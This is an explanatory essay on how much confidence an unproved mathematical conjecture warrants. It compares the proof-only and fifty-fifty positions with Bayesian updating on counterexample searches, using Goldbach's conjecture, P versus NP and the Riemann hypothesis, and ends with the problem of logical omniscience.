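# How confident to be in an unproved mathematical conjecture: waiting for proof, or weighing where it could still fail

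## What is the disagreement over unproved conjectures?

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Mathematicians accept a statement as established only when somebody proves it, but they still hold opinions about unproved statements, some of them very confident. People disagree about what can justify that confidence. Some think it should stay at fifty-fifty until somebody proves or refutes the conjecture. Others adjust their confidence according to how likely it is that a counterexample exists among the cases nobody has ruled out.

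Versions of both positions appear in a short 2011 exchange in the comments under Luke Muehlhauser's *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011) on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. Two readers were discussing how mathematical evidence differs from scientific evidence. One argued that a flawed experiment can still yield something useful, while a proof with a single wrong step leaves its conclusion with "zero utility to the Bayesian". (A Bayesian expresses confidence as a probability and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in.) On this view, anyone who wants the conclusion has to find a new proof.

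The other reader disagreed, citing Alfred Kempe's failed proof of the four colour theorem. The sound parts of that proof still imply that a minimal counterexample, the smallest map that would violate the theorem, must have "a very restricted looking form". The reader argued that someone who knows this should be more confident in the theorem than someone who does not.

The two readers then moved closer to agreement. The stricter one allowed that a merely doubtful premise leaves the conclusion with some value, and added in a last reply that if many clever people know exactly where a counterexample would have to be, look there and find nothing, a Bayesian should take that into account. But the stricter reader considered this a fact about mathematicians that lies outside mathematics, and held that within mathematics the flawed proof still counts for nothing. The more permissive reader admitted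 that nobody seemed to have a good theory of confidence for mathematical statements. The exchange includes the claim that a failed proof changes nothing, but neither reader gave any numbers, so neither claimed that the odds are even.

The Riemann hypothesis, one of the examples from the thread, is no longer a conjecture. It concerns where a certain function takes the value zero. The permissive reader mentioned an argument for it that treats another function as if it were random. Strictly speaking, that assumption is false, but many people took the argument as evidence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, published a computer-checkable proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reported that the proof had passed several independent checks. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's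 weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that a human proof had emerged as well. This outcome does little to settle the disagreement, because even though the people who had been confident were right, someone who had stayed at even odds had not said anything false.

### Proof, counterexample and credence

A proof is a chain of deductions from accepted axioms to the statement, in which each step follows by an accepted rule. Few published proofs spell out every step. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) compares published proofs to blueprints, detailed enough to convince experts that a full formal proof exists.

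Most of the conjectures at issue are general: they claim something about every number, or every map, or every program. A counterexample is a single case in which such a claim fails, and one is enough. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that nobody can write a fifth power as the sum of fewer than five smaller fifth powers (all of them positive whole numbers). The conjecture stood for almost two centuries, until Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found in 1966 that

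27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Euler had claimed that no such equation exists, so this one counterexample disproves his conjecture, however many other cases fit it.

Checking individual cases cannot prove a conjecture that covers infinitely many of them. Computers have verified Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18, but infinitely many even numbers remain. Patterns sometimes hold for a while and then stop. Gowers gives the example of e^(π√163), which begins 262537412640768743.999999999999. Someone who had calculated only that far might well conjecture that the nines go on forever and that the number is a whole number, but the next digit is 2.

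Proof and refutation work differently, and until a conjecture is proved or refuted, a person can only be more or less confident in it. The usual measure of this is a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. A credence of 0.5 means thinking the conjecture equally likely to be true or false. A person's prior is their credence before taking a given piece of evidence into account. This assumes that such numbers make sense for a statement that is already either true or false, which not everyone accepts.

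### Failures that would show and failures that would not

Conjectures differ in how they could be shown to be false. A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would be easy to recognize. A computer can test an even number n by checking, for each odd prime p up to n/2, whether n − p is also prime. For 1984, the prime 5 works because 1979 is prime. There are finitely many primes to check, so the test always ends. If the conjecture is false, some even number has no such pair, and a computer that reached that number would refute the conjecture.

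P versus NP is a different kind of question. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes it as whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. For example, checking that a proposed timetable has no clashes is quick, but finding a timetable without clashes can be very hard. Most researchers believe that the two classes of problem differ (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it since the question was posed in 1971. It was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported on talk of unpublished breakthroughs.

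A counterexample to P ≠ NP would be a program that solves, say, every timetabling problem in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A program that had quickly solved every timetabling problem anyone had tried would not refute the conjecture, because it might give a wrong answer or become extremely slow on some larger input. Only a proof about all inputs could show that it was a counterexample. If P equals NP, a kind of counterexample is already known. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin described a procedure that in effect runs all possible programs side by side and checks their answers. If any program can find solutions within the time limit described above, Levin's procedure can too, though it would be hopelessly slow in practice. Nobody can tell whether it is a counterexample just by watching it run.

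Some conjectures are even harder to refute. Mathematicians widely believe that π is a normal number, meaning that in the long run every string of digits turns up as often as it would in a random sequence. No finite stretch of digits, however balanced or lopsided, could prove or refute this, because the long-run frequencies depend on the digits that come after it. As Gowers notes, computers have produced 62.8 trillion digits without a sign of bias, yet nobody can rule out that every digit is a 0 or a 1 from some point on.

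The difference matters for anyone who wants to base confidence on where a counterexample could still lie. For Goldbach's conjecture, one can name a range of numbers that contains no counterexample, but for P ≠ NP, checking programs one at a time makes no progress, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere, often from related results. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes one such result. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that specialists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for it. Whether that should raise someone's confidence in P ≠ NP depends on how closely they think the two are connected. *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) examines a similar case, the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, and an analogue of it due to André Weil. It shows that if someone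 takes seriously a "bridge" hypothesis linking two fields of mathematics, then under certain conditions the proof of a conjecture in one field raises the probability of its counterpart in the other.

### The updating formula

For conjectures like Goldbach's, a short calculation can quantify the possibilities not yet ruled out. Let p be the prior credence that the conjecture is true, so that 1 − p is the credence that it is false. Suppose someone shows that some of the cases where a counterexample could lie, the excluded region, contain none, either by checking them one by one or by proving something about all of them together. Let s be the chance that, if the conjecture is false, at least one counterexample lies in the excluded region.

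If the conjecture is true, the search was bound to find nothing, so the probability of an empty search is 1. If the conjecture is false, the search finds nothing only when all the counterexamples lie elsewhere, which has probability 1 − s. An empty search can therefore come about in two ways. Either the conjecture is true, with probability p, or it is false and its counterexamples are elsewhere, with probability (1 − p)(1 − s). Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence, is to take the share of the total that belongs to the true case:

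**new credence = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))**

With a prior of 0.5, three values of s give the following.

| s | Calculation | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1) | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) | 0.99 |

If 100 of 200 conjectures are true and s is 0.9, a search exposes about 90 of the 100 false ones. All 100 true ones survive along with about 10 false ones, so about 91% of the survivors are true. A search that finds no counterexample multiplies the odds in favour of a conjecture by 1/(1 − s), which is 10 when s is 0.9 and 100 when s is 0.99. The factors for successive searches multiply, provided that each new s is the chance of catching a counterexample that the earlier searches missed. Two searches at 0.9 then have the same effect as one at 0.99.

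Proof is the limiting case, where s equals 1 and every place a counterexample could be has been excluded. The new credence is then 1 for any prior above 0. The formula assumes that the checking was free of mistakes. It also covers only searches that find no counterexample, which can never lower the credence below the prior. A search that finds one reduces the credence to 0. Other kinds of evidence, such as the failure of a closely related conjecture, require going back to Bayes' rule and estimating how probable that evidence would be if the conjecture were true and if it were false.

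The arithmetic is easy, but s is hard to determine because its value can't be looked up. For Goldbach's conjecture, s is the chance that, if the conjecture is false, its smallest counterexample is below 4 × 10¹⁸.

### Two ways to treat s

The proof-only view is that confidence in a conjecture should change only with proof or refutation. Someone who holds this view can set s to 0, which makes the new credence equal to p however large the search. That means being sure that, if the conjecture is false, all its counterexamples lie outside the excluded region. Or they can decline to estimate s, in which case the formula gives only a range of credences. With a prior of 0.5, the range runs from 0.5 up to 1, and they stay at 0.5 because they see no reason to move. The view doesn't require starting at even odds, since that is a choice of p and not s, so someone could start at 0.8 and stay there until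 a proof or refutation.

There are good reasons to refuse to assign a credence to an unproved conjecture. A pollster can estimate how likely a survey is to miss something because the sample is random, but people who check conjectures test the smallest numbers, because those are the ones they can reach. The philosopher Alan Baker, whose argument Gowers reports, pointed out that the numbers below any fixed limit are "minuscule", in the sense that almost all numbers are far bigger. Any value of s then looks like a guess about numbers nobody has checked, which makes the resulting credence a guess too. Mathematicians' guesses are also open to doubt. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, in *Guessing the Truth*, reports that colleagues often claimed to be pretty good at predicting how open problems would turn out, but he thinks this is not quite true. Small doubts also add up, so somebody who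 builds an argument on ten independent conjectures, each with a credence of 0.99, should put only about 0.90 on all ten being true. Ten proved theorems bring no such loss as long as their proofs are sound. Someone who waits for proof can still work on a conjecture, or explore what would follow from it, without claiming to know how likely it is.

On the counterexample view, confidence in a conjecture should depend on how likely it is that a counterexample remains in the places not yet excluded. Its defenders can keep the ordinary standard for calling something a theorem, but they deny that all unproved statements should be treated alike. Gowers observes that mathematicians are extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture and almost certain that P ≠ NP, but would not be unduly surprised by a much faster way to factorise large numbers. He argues that research depends on such judgements. To get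 from one statement to another, a mathematician often looks for an intermediate statement, and with several candidates has to decide which to try first and when to give up on it. Someone who gave every candidate a 50% chance of being true could not use likelihood of truth to choose between them.

The philosopher David Corfield (2001) argues from consistency that Bayesianism in science requires Bayesianism in mathematics. Bayesians usually present their method as fit for all uncertain reasoning, and scientists' reasoning is full of mathematics. On this view, it would be odd for people who estimate equally awkward quantities elsewhere to refuse to estimate s because it is hard.

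The counterexample view also doesn't require anyone to give large searches much weight. Mathematics often helps in setting s by showing what a counterexample would have to look like or roughly how large it would have to be. Someone who has reason to think that a conjecture, if false, would first fail at a gigantic number should set s close to 0. If s is 0.05, a search through trillions of cases that finds no counterexample raises a credence of 0.5 to only about 0.51.

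## Should an unproved conjecture count as fifty-fifty?

People who give an unproved conjecture a credence of 0.5 often appeal to the principle of indifference, an old rule for assigning probabilities without evidence. Under this rule, someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them all the same probability. A conjecture is either true or false, so someone with no reason to favour either answer should give each a probability of one half. Extending this argument to every unproved conjecture requires another premise, that only a proof or a refutation could be a reason to favour one answer.

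The physicist Luboš Motl applied this reasoning to P versus NP in *Lack of surprises in discrete mathematics?* (2015). He wrote that people with neither a proof nor a disproof should stay "about 50-50 open-minded". A fast method for the travelling salesman problem (finding a short route through a set of towns) would settle the question, and Motl thinks people have hardly begun to look for one. In his view, all known methods amount to brute force, so people have in effect tested one method and found it slow. He compares this to checking a single exponent in Fermat's last theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

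Motl also distrusts arguments from similar cases, because any case belongs to several groups. Most people in 1930s Czechoslovakia preferred to speak Czech or Slovak, but most in the Sudetenland preferred German. Even there, a visitor sent by Czech allies might meet a Czech speaker first. Likewise, P versus NP may resemble many problems that have no fast method, but nobody picked it from among them at random.

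Mathematical practice gives even odds some indirect support. When a reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked whether the lack of counterexamples justifies believing Goldbach's conjecture, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (2011) replied that it shouldn't convince mathematicians, who "rightly suspend belief" until they have a proof or counterexample. The evidence people do have can also mislead them, usually without their noticing. *Surprises in mathematics and theory* (Lipton, 2009) lists reasons why a whole field can guess wrong: it may have looked only at small or special cases, relied on a false analogy, preferred the answer that would make the world simpler, or lacked imagination.

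One half is clearly the right probability for some unproved claims, such as the claim that the digit of π in the 10^100th decimal place is even. That place is far beyond any that computers have reached, and nobody knows of anything special about it. Five of the ten possible digits are even, and the digits computed so far are even about as often as they are odd. Someone who bet on whether each of a thousand such digits was even could expect to win about half the time.

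One half is right here because of the symmetry between even and odd, not because a proof is missing. It is equally unproved that the digit is a 7, but the sensible credence for that is 0.1. Giving 0.5 to each of the ten possible digits would make the probabilities add up to 5 instead of 1. A conjecture and its negation rarely have that symmetry. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is true only if infinitely many even numbers all have the same property, so a single exception would make it false.

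Motl reserves even odds for problems in discrete mathematics that have no real precedent. He thinks people should have considered Fermat's last theorem probably right before anyone proved it, and he was confident of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that anyone can draw this line. He points out that the whole numbers are discrete too, and asks whether Motl also gives Goldbach's conjecture even odds.

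Aaronson also recalls a man on television who gave the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, a 50% chance of destroying the world because nobody had proved that it would or wouldn't. Motl agrees that this is absurd, since there is overwhelming evidence that the collider is safe. Both accept that evidence short of proof can count, but they disagree about whether there is any for P ≠ NP.

Aaronson thinks the evidence justifies about 99% confidence that P does not equal NP. Researchers have shown that tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for everything in NP. They have found fast methods for tens of thousands of other problems. P would equal NP if even one problem belonged to both groups, but no such problem has been found. One of the near misses Aaronson describes is set cover, the problem of covering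 n items with as few sets as possible from a given collection. A simple fast method never uses more than ln n times the minimum number of sets, where ln is the natural logarithm. Other researchers proved that a fast method guaranteeing even slightly less than ln n times the minimum would make P equal NP.

This is much more than one test of one method, so it answers Motl's comparison with a single exponent. It is harder to say how much more, because known connections between these problems mean the tests aren't independent, so counting them overstates their weight. Aaronson's 99% is a judgement, not the result of a formula. Still, someone who wants to stay at 50% has to explain why none of the many opportunities for P to equal NP produced that result, and the lack of a proof doesn't explain it.

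### Even odds, no odds and a range

Motl has, and recommends, a credence of one half in P ≠ NP, whereas the mathematicians Pogge has in mind suspend belief, which means having no credence at all. A third option is to have a range of credences, such as everything from 0.2 to 0.9, because the evidence doesn't single out a number. The three are easy to confuse because in conversation people express all of them as "I don't know".

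The difference affects how someone should bet. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true. For someone with a credence of one half, the ticket is worth $1.50 on average, so they should buy it. For someone whose credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, it is worth between 60 cents and $2.70, which doesn't settle whether to buy. Someone who has suspended belief has no figure and must decide on other grounds.

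Someone who gives a probability of one half to each of two unrelated conjectures has to give one quarter to both being true, while someone who suspends belief in each is not committed to that figure.

A person can also be undecided because of the evidence. Gowers describes Andrew Odlyzko, a leading expert on computing the zeros of the zeta function (the function in the Riemann hypothesis), as completely agnostic about the hypothesis. Odlyzko had computed 175 million consecutive zeros in a region where a counterexample seemed more likely than usual, and had found none. But he thought the function settled into its long-run behaviour so slowly that even these zeros might not be typical of those much further out. This gave him a reason to think that s in the updating formula was small. His agnosticism is consistent with the counterexample view, because it rests on a judgement about where counterexamples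 could be.

### When one conjecture implies another

Giving every unproved conjecture even odds causes problems when two conjectures are related. The strong form of Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. The weak form is that every odd number greater than 7 is the sum of three odd primes. The strong form implies the weak one, because subtracting 3 from any odd number greater than 7 leaves an even number greater than 4. If the strong form is true, that even number is the sum of two odd primes, so the original number is the sum of those two primes and 3.

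Suppose that somebody gives both forms a credence of one half while both are open. Since the weak form holds whenever the strong one does, the probability that both are true is just the probability of the strong form. If someone then proves the weak form, the new credence in the strong form should be

**P(strong | weak) = P(strong and weak) / P(weak) = P(strong) / P(weak) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1**

where the bar means "given". A proof of the weak form would therefore make this person certain of the strong form. Harald Helfgott proved the weak form in 2013, and nobody took that as a proof of the strong one. The strong form was still a conjecture on 4 December 2026, when Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used a deliberately misleading version of it to test proof-checking software.

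The contradiction existed before Helfgott proved the weak form of Goldbach's conjecture. The strong form implies the weak one, so giving each a credence of one half leaves no probability that the weak form is true and the strong form false. People adopt the fifty-fifty rule out of caution, but here it makes them certain that the two forms are either both true or both false.

Choosing a number other than 0.5 doesn't save the view that confidence in a conjecture should stay fixed until someone settles that conjecture. Suppose confidence in the strong form is 0.8 both before and after the weak form is proved. Because the strong form implies the weak one, confidence in the strong form after the proof should be 0.8 / P(weak), which equals 0.8 only if P(weak) was already 1. A defender could instead allow proofs of related statements to count. Someone who gives 0.5 to the strong form and 0.75 to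 the weak one would then raise the strong form to about 0.67 when the weak one is proved. This is consistent, but it no longer gives every unproved conjecture 0.5, since the weak form was also unproved and started at 0.75.

The same difficulty arises within a single conjecture. Consider the statements that Goldbach's conjecture has no counterexample below 10, none below 100, none below 1,000 and so on. Each implies the ones before it, and the full conjecture implies them all. If someone gives each of these statements and the full conjecture a credence of one half, confirming the first must make them certain of the rest. They would become certain of Goldbach's conjecture after checking only the even numbers below 10, which takes a few sums such as 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5.

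The chain can begin beyond the numbers that computers have checked, with no counterexample below 10^19, and then none below 10^20. This answers the objection that nobody should be at one half on something they can check in their head. If each claim in the chain gets one half, a search up to 10^19 that finds no counterexample would produce the same certainty as before. To avoid this, credence has to fall somewhere along the chain. If someone gives 0.9 to there being no counterexample below 10^19 and 0.5 to there being none at all, a search up to 10^19 that finds none raises the second figure to 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56.

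Assigning a probability of one half to each case leads to the opposite extreme. Suppose each even number independently has a 50% chance of being the sum of two odd primes. The chance that ten such numbers all have this property is (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. For a hundred it is less than one in 10^30, and for infinitely many it is 0. A search that leaves cases unchecked could never raise a credence of 0 in the full conjecture, because the updating formula would still return 0.

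If the principle of indifference gives each case of a conjecture a credence of one half, and the infinitely many cases are independent, the full conjecture has a credence of zero. If the cases are all true or all false together, it has a credence of one half, and weaker connections give something in between. The principle doesn't specify how the cases are connected or how to divide up the possibilities. Goldbach's conjecture might have no counterexamples, finitely many or infinitely many, and treating these three possibilities alike gives the conjecture one third. So the credence can be one half, one third or zero depending on how someone describes the question, even if they have learned nothing new about it.

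These contradictions assume that credences in mathematics obey the rules of probability, which some people dispute. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. Corfield argues that Bayesians must drop this assumption to make sense of mathematical reasoning. But dropping it doesn't help the fifty-fifty rule much, because anyone can follow the few lines it takes to derive weak Goldbach from strong Goldbach.

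### Proved or disproved?

A LessWrong post, *What should a Bayesian do given probability of proving X*, asks whether a different rule would be reasonable. Instead of starting at one half, a person estimates how likely it is that someone will prove the conjecture X and how likely it is that someone will disprove it. Then

**credence in X = P(X will be proved) / (P(X will be proved) + P(X will be disproved))**

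If a proof seems three times as likely as a disproof, the credence is 0.75. This method is attractive partly because people often have a feeling for the two probabilities. In the post's examples, Fermat's last theorem and the four colour problem, people could judge how much evidence the lack of a known counterexample provided. Once somebody announced a proof, they could also consider its author's reputation and approach.

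A conjecture can be likely to be true but unlikely to be proved. Imagine 1,000 conjectures, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. The false ones have counterexamples that a computer can usually find, while the true ones need a new theory. Suppose that in the next century mathematicians refute 90 of the false ones and prove only 45 of the true ones.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 |
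| Settled within a century | 45 proved | 90 refuted |
| Still open | 855 | 10 |

If the rule counts only what happens in that century, it gives each conjecture a credence of 45 / (45 + 90), or about 0.33, although 90% of them are true. About 99% of those still open at the end are true. The rule misleads here because it treats the difficulty of finding a proof as evidence against the conjecture.

P versus NP may be a real example of this imbalance. Aaronson says that researchers find new algorithms much more often than proofs that no fast algorithm exists, and that they partly understand why, having shown that several standard methods can't produce such a proof. If P equals NP, someone might find a fast algorithm and show that it works. If P doesn't equal NP, proving it could take far longer, and anyone using the rule would have too little confidence in P ≠ NP.

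The rule can also give too high a credence. If the counterexamples in the table were so large that mathematicians could refute only 1% of the false conjectures, the rule would give 45 / (45 + 1), or about 0.98. It gives the right answer only when a true conjecture is as likely to be proved as a false one is to be refuted. The post uses free will as an extreme case. If someone could disprove the existence of free will but nobody could ever prove it, the rule would give it a credence of 0.

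The rule does give the right price for a certain kind of bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if someone proves the conjecture and nothing if someone refutes it, and the buyer gets their money back if neither happens within the century. In the example, a fair price would be about 33 cents, because only the settled conjectures affect what the buyer gains or loses. Traders can therefore price these tickets sensibly even though the price is weak evidence of how many of the conjectures are true.

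The rule's figure also changes when mathematicians get better tools. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems in the last few months. If such tools raised the share of true conjectures that get proved from 5% to 50%, and the share of false ones that get refuted stayed at 90%, the figure would rise from 0.33 to 0.83, even though nobody would have learned anything about whether a particular conjecture was true.

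Past conjectures are a biased guide to the two probabilities because, according to a footnote in the LessWrong post, mathematicians take an interest only in conjectures without counterexamples. Someone who notices a pattern in the first twenty cases and conjectures that it continues has chosen a statement that was certain to pass those twenty tests. If their prior already reflects how conjectures of this kind usually turn out, counting the twenty cases again as evidence makes them overconfident.

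People also forget many of the failures. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and estimated that half of them are settled within about a century, but it cautions that biases probably distort the data. A conjecture that someone refutes soon after it is posed is unlikely to get a Wikipedia page. A list of famous conjectures therefore tends to contain too few refutations, which makes the next conjecture look more likely to be true than it is. The difficulty of finding proofs had the opposite effect in the table, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

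### What a defender can still say

The most direct way to avoid inconsistent credences is to suspend belief and refuse to give any number. The usual objection is that mathematicians need some idea of what is likely to decide what to work on. Gowers partly answers this objection. Early in his career he spent a long time trying to prove a statement about Banach spaces, a kind of infinite-dimensional space, that turned out to be false, and some of the ideas helped him solve other problems. He adds that for some problems, looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample are almost the same activity. When they differ, a mathematician with limited time has to choose, and one who keeps choosing to look for proofs is acting much like someone who thinks the conjecture is probably true.

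A range of credences gives the proof-only view a more precise defence, provided the range is as wide as possible. Suppose the range contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1, and a search with s = 0.99 finds no counterexample. A prior of 0.5 rises to 0.99, but a prior of 0.0001 rises only to about 0.01, and lower priors end up lower still, so the range as a whole still runs from 0 to 1. A proof, however, takes every prior in it to 1. This is what the proof-only view requires. It is also consistent with the Goldbach example, because every pair of credences in the range can give the weak form at least as much as the strong one.

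Such a wide range is also nearly useless. No one has proved that the hundred digits of π starting at the 10^100th place are all 7s, and almost anyone would put the chance of that at around 1 in 10^100. Someone who gives every unproved statement the widest range can't say that this is less likely than Goldbach's conjecture. If they narrow the range to exclude silly answers, evidence starts to move it. With s = 0.9, for example, a range of 0.2 to 0.8 becomes about 0.71 to 0.98.

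As Corfield explains, the mathematician George Pólya thought that new evidence entitles people to say in which direction their confidence should change, but not by how much. On this view, those who mainly object to made-up numbers could agree that an empty search counts in favour of a conjecture without estimating s. They would still be giving up the proof-only view, because their confidence would rise without a proof.

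The defence that best fits mathematicians' habits separates knowing from betting. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of a million should bet heavily that it will lose, but they don't know that it will until the draw. Similarly, a mathematician could stake a lot on Goldbach's conjecture and still decline to say they know it is true. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof of P ≠ NP, and Aaronson promised to add $200,000 to the prize money if it held up. He thought P ≠ NP was almost certainly true but Deolalikar's proof was almost certainly wrong. In *The ethics of scientific betting* he reports that a colleague objected to the bet, arguing that computer scientists should offer only scientific arguments in public and keep their guesses about a proof to themselves.

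The colleague's rule is about what to say in public, so it leaves people free to hold and revise private guesses. Similarly, Pogge thinks mathematicians are right to suspend belief in Goldbach's conjecture, but after a rough probability calculation he announces that he now believes it himself. If the proof-only view is a standard for what mathematicians may assert as known, he can accept it and still be confident. On that reading, the view is no longer about how confident to be, so it doesn't conflict with the counterexample view.

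## What can the probability of a mathematical statement mean?

Anyone who gives a conjecture a credence, whether 0.5 or 0.99, assumes that mathematical statements can have probabilities. One objection is that a conjecture is already true or false, so chance plays no part. Gowers answers that a coin that has been tossed and covered is also already heads or tails, but anyone who hasn't seen it can still sensibly give heads a probability of one half.

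Conjectures raise a harder problem. Someone who looks under the hand learns a new fact about the world, but someone who wonders whether a particular even number is the sum of two primes already has all the facts they need, because the answer follows from the rules of arithmetic. They just haven't worked it out, and standard probability theory doesn't allow for that kind of uncertainty.

Probability theory has trouble with mathematical statements because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) apply this rule to the 87,653rd digit of π in *Logical Induction*. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic alone, so any true statement of arithmetic, such as 1 + 1 = 2, implies it. A person who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be just as certain that the digit is a 7, even if they have never calculated it.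 The theory therefore assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs.

### Shalizi's objection

In a blog post, *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), the statistician Cosma Shalizi turned this into an argument against assigning probabilities to conjectures. Probability theory starts with a set of possible outcomes. For a die, these are the six faces, and an event such as "even" is a set containing three of them. For mathematics, each outcome would have to be something like a whole mathematical world, where every statement is either true or false. Logicians call such a world a model of the axioms if all the axioms are true in it. The probability of a conjecture would then be the total probability of the models in which it is true.

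If the worlds obey different axioms, a conjecture can be true in some and false in others. Shalizi sets this case aside as boring.

Suppose instead that all the worlds obey the same axioms, and that the axioms prove or refute the conjecture. A theorem is true in every model, so it has probability 1, and a refuted statement has probability 0. Evidence can't change either probability. If the usual axioms prove Goldbach's conjecture, it already had probability 1 when Goldbach suggested it in 1742. Applying the updating formula for searches changes nothing either, because the absence of a counterexample below 4 × 10^18 is itself a theorem and so had probability 1 before the search.

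The remaining possibility is that the axioms don't decide the conjecture. It is then true in some models and false in others, and its probability can be, say, 0.7. But proving theorems can't change this figure. If R is the conjecture and T is any theorem, then

**P(R | T) = P(R and T) / P(T) = P(R) / 1 = P(R)**

so a mathematician could prove theorems for a century and stay at 0.7.

For Goldbach's conjecture, that 0.7 wouldn't even measure what people want to know. If some ordinary even number were a counterexample, a finite calculation would show this, and the standard axioms for the whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic, could reproduce that calculation and refute the conjecture. So if the axioms neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture, it has no ordinary counterexample and is true. It would then fail only in models with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, which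 the axioms can't exclude. Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that probabilities of this kind capture uncertainty about which model is the true whole numbers. This argument doesn't work for P ≠ NP, because no finite calculation exposes a counterexample to it.

Probability theory gives probabilities only to a chosen collection of events, so Shalizi considers limiting that collection to what people can easily deduce. Goldbach's conjecture would then have no probability of its own, only a lower and an upper limit set by the events in the collection. But each of those events is a theorem or a refuted statement, with probability 1 or 0, so the limits are 0 and 1, the same uninformative range that comes from admitting every possible prior. The collection also has to include whatever people can build from its members with "and", "or" and "not", which brings back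 arbitrarily long deductions. Shalizi concludes that the Bayesian reasoner, who never needs to prove anything, is a "very, very bad formalization" of a human mathematician.

The objection applies as much to the fifty-fifty rule as to the counterexample view, because a credence of 0.5 in a provable statement violates the standard theory just as 0.99 does. Only suspending belief and giving no number avoids it.

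People who give numbers may still be reasonable. Corfield, in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, considers a bet on the trillionth decimal digit of π, which nobody had computed when he wrote. A sensible person would have preferred a bet that the digit was from 0 to 8 to a bet at the same odds that it was 9. But if the digit is 9, the standard theory requires the opposite preference, even from someone who can't calculate the digit. Most people would take this as a reason to change the theory.

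### Credences for people who haven't done the working

Under the standard theory, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π should compute it first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out this awkward consequence of his own theory, and the philosopher Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) responded by weakening the rules. In Corfield's description of the weaker rules, a person may give some probability to any statement they don't know to be false. For Hacking, someone can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they have never put the two together. A person's credence in B has to be at least as high as their credence in A only once they know that A implies B.

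The usual defence of the stricter rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. A bookmaker who has computed the digit could exploit someone who hasn't, but Corfield replies that this shows only that the bookmaker knows more. The same person would lose money betting on the date of an election against someone who already knew it, without having made any error of logic.

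However, it would be foolish to bet on a digit without looking it up if that only took pressing a button. Hacking explains this with the ordinary principle that people should do what they expect to benefit them most. If a correct guess wins $10, a blind guess is worth about $1 and knowing the digit is worth $10, so computing it is worthwhile if it costs less than $9. The same principle applies to checking the colour of one's socks before betting on it. Logical omniscience treats the two cases differently, because it requires people to do every calculation but doesn't require them to check their socks.

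The logician Haim Gaifman helped develop the account of probabilities as measures over models in the 1960s. In 2004 he proposed a theory for reasoners with limited resources, in which credences cover a limited set of statements and have to respect only the deductions a reasoner can make within that set. An approach like this can be applied to three statements: the strong form of Goldbach's conjecture, the weak form, and the claim that the strong form has no counterexample below 10^19. Each can be labelled true or false, which gives eight combinations. Someone who knows that the strong form implies the other two statements can rule out three of the eight combinations, and might give the remaining five the starting credences shown here.

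| Strong form | Weak form | None below 10^19 | At the start | After a proof of the weak form | After an empty search to 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| false | true | true | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| false | true | false | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| false | false | true | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| false | false | false | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Each discovery removes some rows, and the person scales up the probabilities of the rest so they again add up to 1. At most one row can be correct and the others describe impossible mathematics, but the person can't yet tell which rows are impossible.

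This partly answers Shalizi, who complains that Corfield gives up logical omniscience without explaining what should replace the usual machinery. The table is an ordinary probability space whose five outcomes are combinations the person hasn't ruled out, rather than models of the axioms. A theorem can therefore start with a probability below 1, and people can learn from proving it.

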